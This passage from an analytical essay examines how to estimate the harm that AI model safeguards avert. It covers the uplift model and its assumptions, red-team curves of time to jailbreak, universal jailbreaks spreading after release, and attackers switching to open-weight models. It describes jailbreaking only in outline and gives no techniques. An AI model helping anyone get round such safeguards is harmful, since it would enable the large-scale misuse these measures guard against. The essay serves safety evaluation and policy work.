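Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after working for a time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model, with the unguarded model and with the guarded one. Only *p*(*t*) changes. (The paper's printed equation for a world without the model uses the unguarded model's success curve, evidently by mistake.)

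The red team's results determine the guarded curve. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a week with an unguarded model needs *r*/*Q* weeks to make *r* requests. With the guarded model, the same attacker makes the same progress but needs an extra *E*(*r*) weeks to get round the safeguards:

*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*.

Suppose that an attacker would make ten requests a week with an unguarded model, will give up after 12 weeks, and is delayed by safeguards for an extra 0.15 weeks on each request. The attacker completes 48 requests in the 12 weeks, which would take 4.8 weeks without safeguards. If the attacker instead spends two weeks finding a jailbreak that works on every request, the remaining ten weeks are enough for 100 requests. The harm avoided therefore depends heavily on the shape of the red team's curve, which can't be recovered from a single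 figure for hours to the first jailbreak.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The uplift model depends on six assumptions:

1. Novices cause large-scale harm only through attempts that last at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
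5. Attackers send a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one.
6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its inputs so that the errors overstate the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. A capable model might attract people who would never have tried without it, and a fixed number of attempts leaves them out unless the developer sets the number high. Attempts also stop being independent when somebody publishes a jailbreak, because every attacker can then use it.

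To handle published jailbreaks, the safety case requires the developer to keep red-teaming after release, watch black markets and social media for new jailbreaks, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. A month is fast enough there because novices need a long time to finish their projects, so the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. A month would be too slow to stop the attacker in Google's report who stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question.

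The imaginary developer in the safety case also estimates how much risk its model adds, rather than how much harm its safeguards avoid. It subtracts the risk without the model from the risk with the safeguarded model. Subtracting the risk with the safeguarded model from the risk with an unguarded one, using the same inputs, would give the harm avoided. But inputs that are cautious for the first estimate may not be cautious for the second. For example, a developer that assumes too many attempts will overestimate both the risk its model adds and the benefit of its safeguards.

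Substitution causes the same problem. In the uplift model, an attacker who meets a refusal keeps working on the safeguard until time runs out, but a real attacker can switch to an open-weight model. Leaving this out probably does little to weaken an argument that the product is safe, but it can greatly overstate the harm avoided. Anyone using the uplift model to estimate harm avoided would have to add *d* and *u* to it.

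Much of the evidence in the example is judgement. The only support listed for the claim that all six assumptions are cautious is "Expert assessment". Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and can give a false sense of safety when risks are hard to model. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it generally more helpful than no model. Clymer and colleagues are right if the developer publishes its inputs, because critics can then change the number they doubt and see whether the conclusion still holds. The warning from Ziosi and colleagues would apply if the developer stated only that risk is below the limit.

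Companies had not got this far in 2025. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards, but not a full safety case. He judged that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework listed only "potential" ways to check whether safeguards work. They also found that it did not cover the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra has since reached in cybersecurity.

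Safeguards are also only one way to lower the estimated harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that society can instead prepare for new capabilities, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, such preparation lowers the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage a successful attack does, and it works whichever AI model the attacker uses.

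### How to supply the missing inputs

Moderate uncertainty about each input produces a wide range of possible results. Suppose researchers know only that *b* lies between 0.5 and 0.95, *d* between 0.3 and 0.9, and *u* between 0.5 and 0.95. The share of added risk removed could then be anywhere from 7% to 81%. With the other two inputs at their midpoints, moving *d* across its range changes the answer by 32 percentage points, compared with 25 for *b* and 20 for *u*. These ranges are invented, but they show why further red-teaming alone can't settle the question.

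| Input | What would supply it |
|---|---|
| Added risk (p₁ − p₀) | Uplift trials with current unguarded models, including trained people as well as novices |
| Share denied help (*b*) | Red-team curves for the system that customers actually use, with the time taken to fix each jailbreak |
| Share who switch (*d*) | Records, matched across companies, of what blocked users do next |
| Uplift from the substitute (*u*) | An extra group in uplift trials that uses the best open-weight model |
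| Number of attackers | Confirmed attempts per million conversations, combined with police and intelligence estimates |
| Harm per successful attack | Investigations of real incidents that establish which model the attacker used |

The easiest addition is probably the one for *u*. Researchers who already plan to compare an unguarded model with the internet alone could add a group that uses an open-weight model. If 55% of people complete a task with the internet, 69% with the unguarded model and 65% with the open-weight model, *u* is (65 − 55) ÷ (69 − 55), or about 0.7. The estimate becomes unstable when the unguarded model's uplift is close to zero, but in that case refusals can prevent little harm.

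The share of people who switch to another model is much harder to measure. A volunteer's decision to switch is weak evidence of what a criminal would do, and a company cannot see what people do after they leave its platform. Companies could compare details of banned accounts, as they already do in some investigations, and count how many banned users reappear on other platforms. That count would be a minimum because it would leave out people who switch to a model on their own computers.

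Evidence from outside the platforms could fill part of this gap. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, proposes tracing harmful images in circulation back to the model that produced them, as a rough measure of how well that model's safeguards work. Cyberattack investigators could similarly use stolen keys, chat logs or code left on a victim's computers to record which models the attackers used. A biological attack might leave no such trace, and people can hide the source of a text answer by copying it out much more easily than they can disguise an image.

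Most of these measurements need the companies' cooperation, and *Position* notes that companies may have little incentive to give researchers access. Outside the European Union, reporting of serious incidents is largely voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies share usage data mostly by choice, and that public incident databases over-represent high-profile misuse. They also say that a company that hires its own assessor may set the assessment's scope and be able to block publication of a bad result. A regulator could choose the assessor instead and require every company to report the same few figures, starting with confirmed misuse per million conversations and the time taken to fix each jailbreak.
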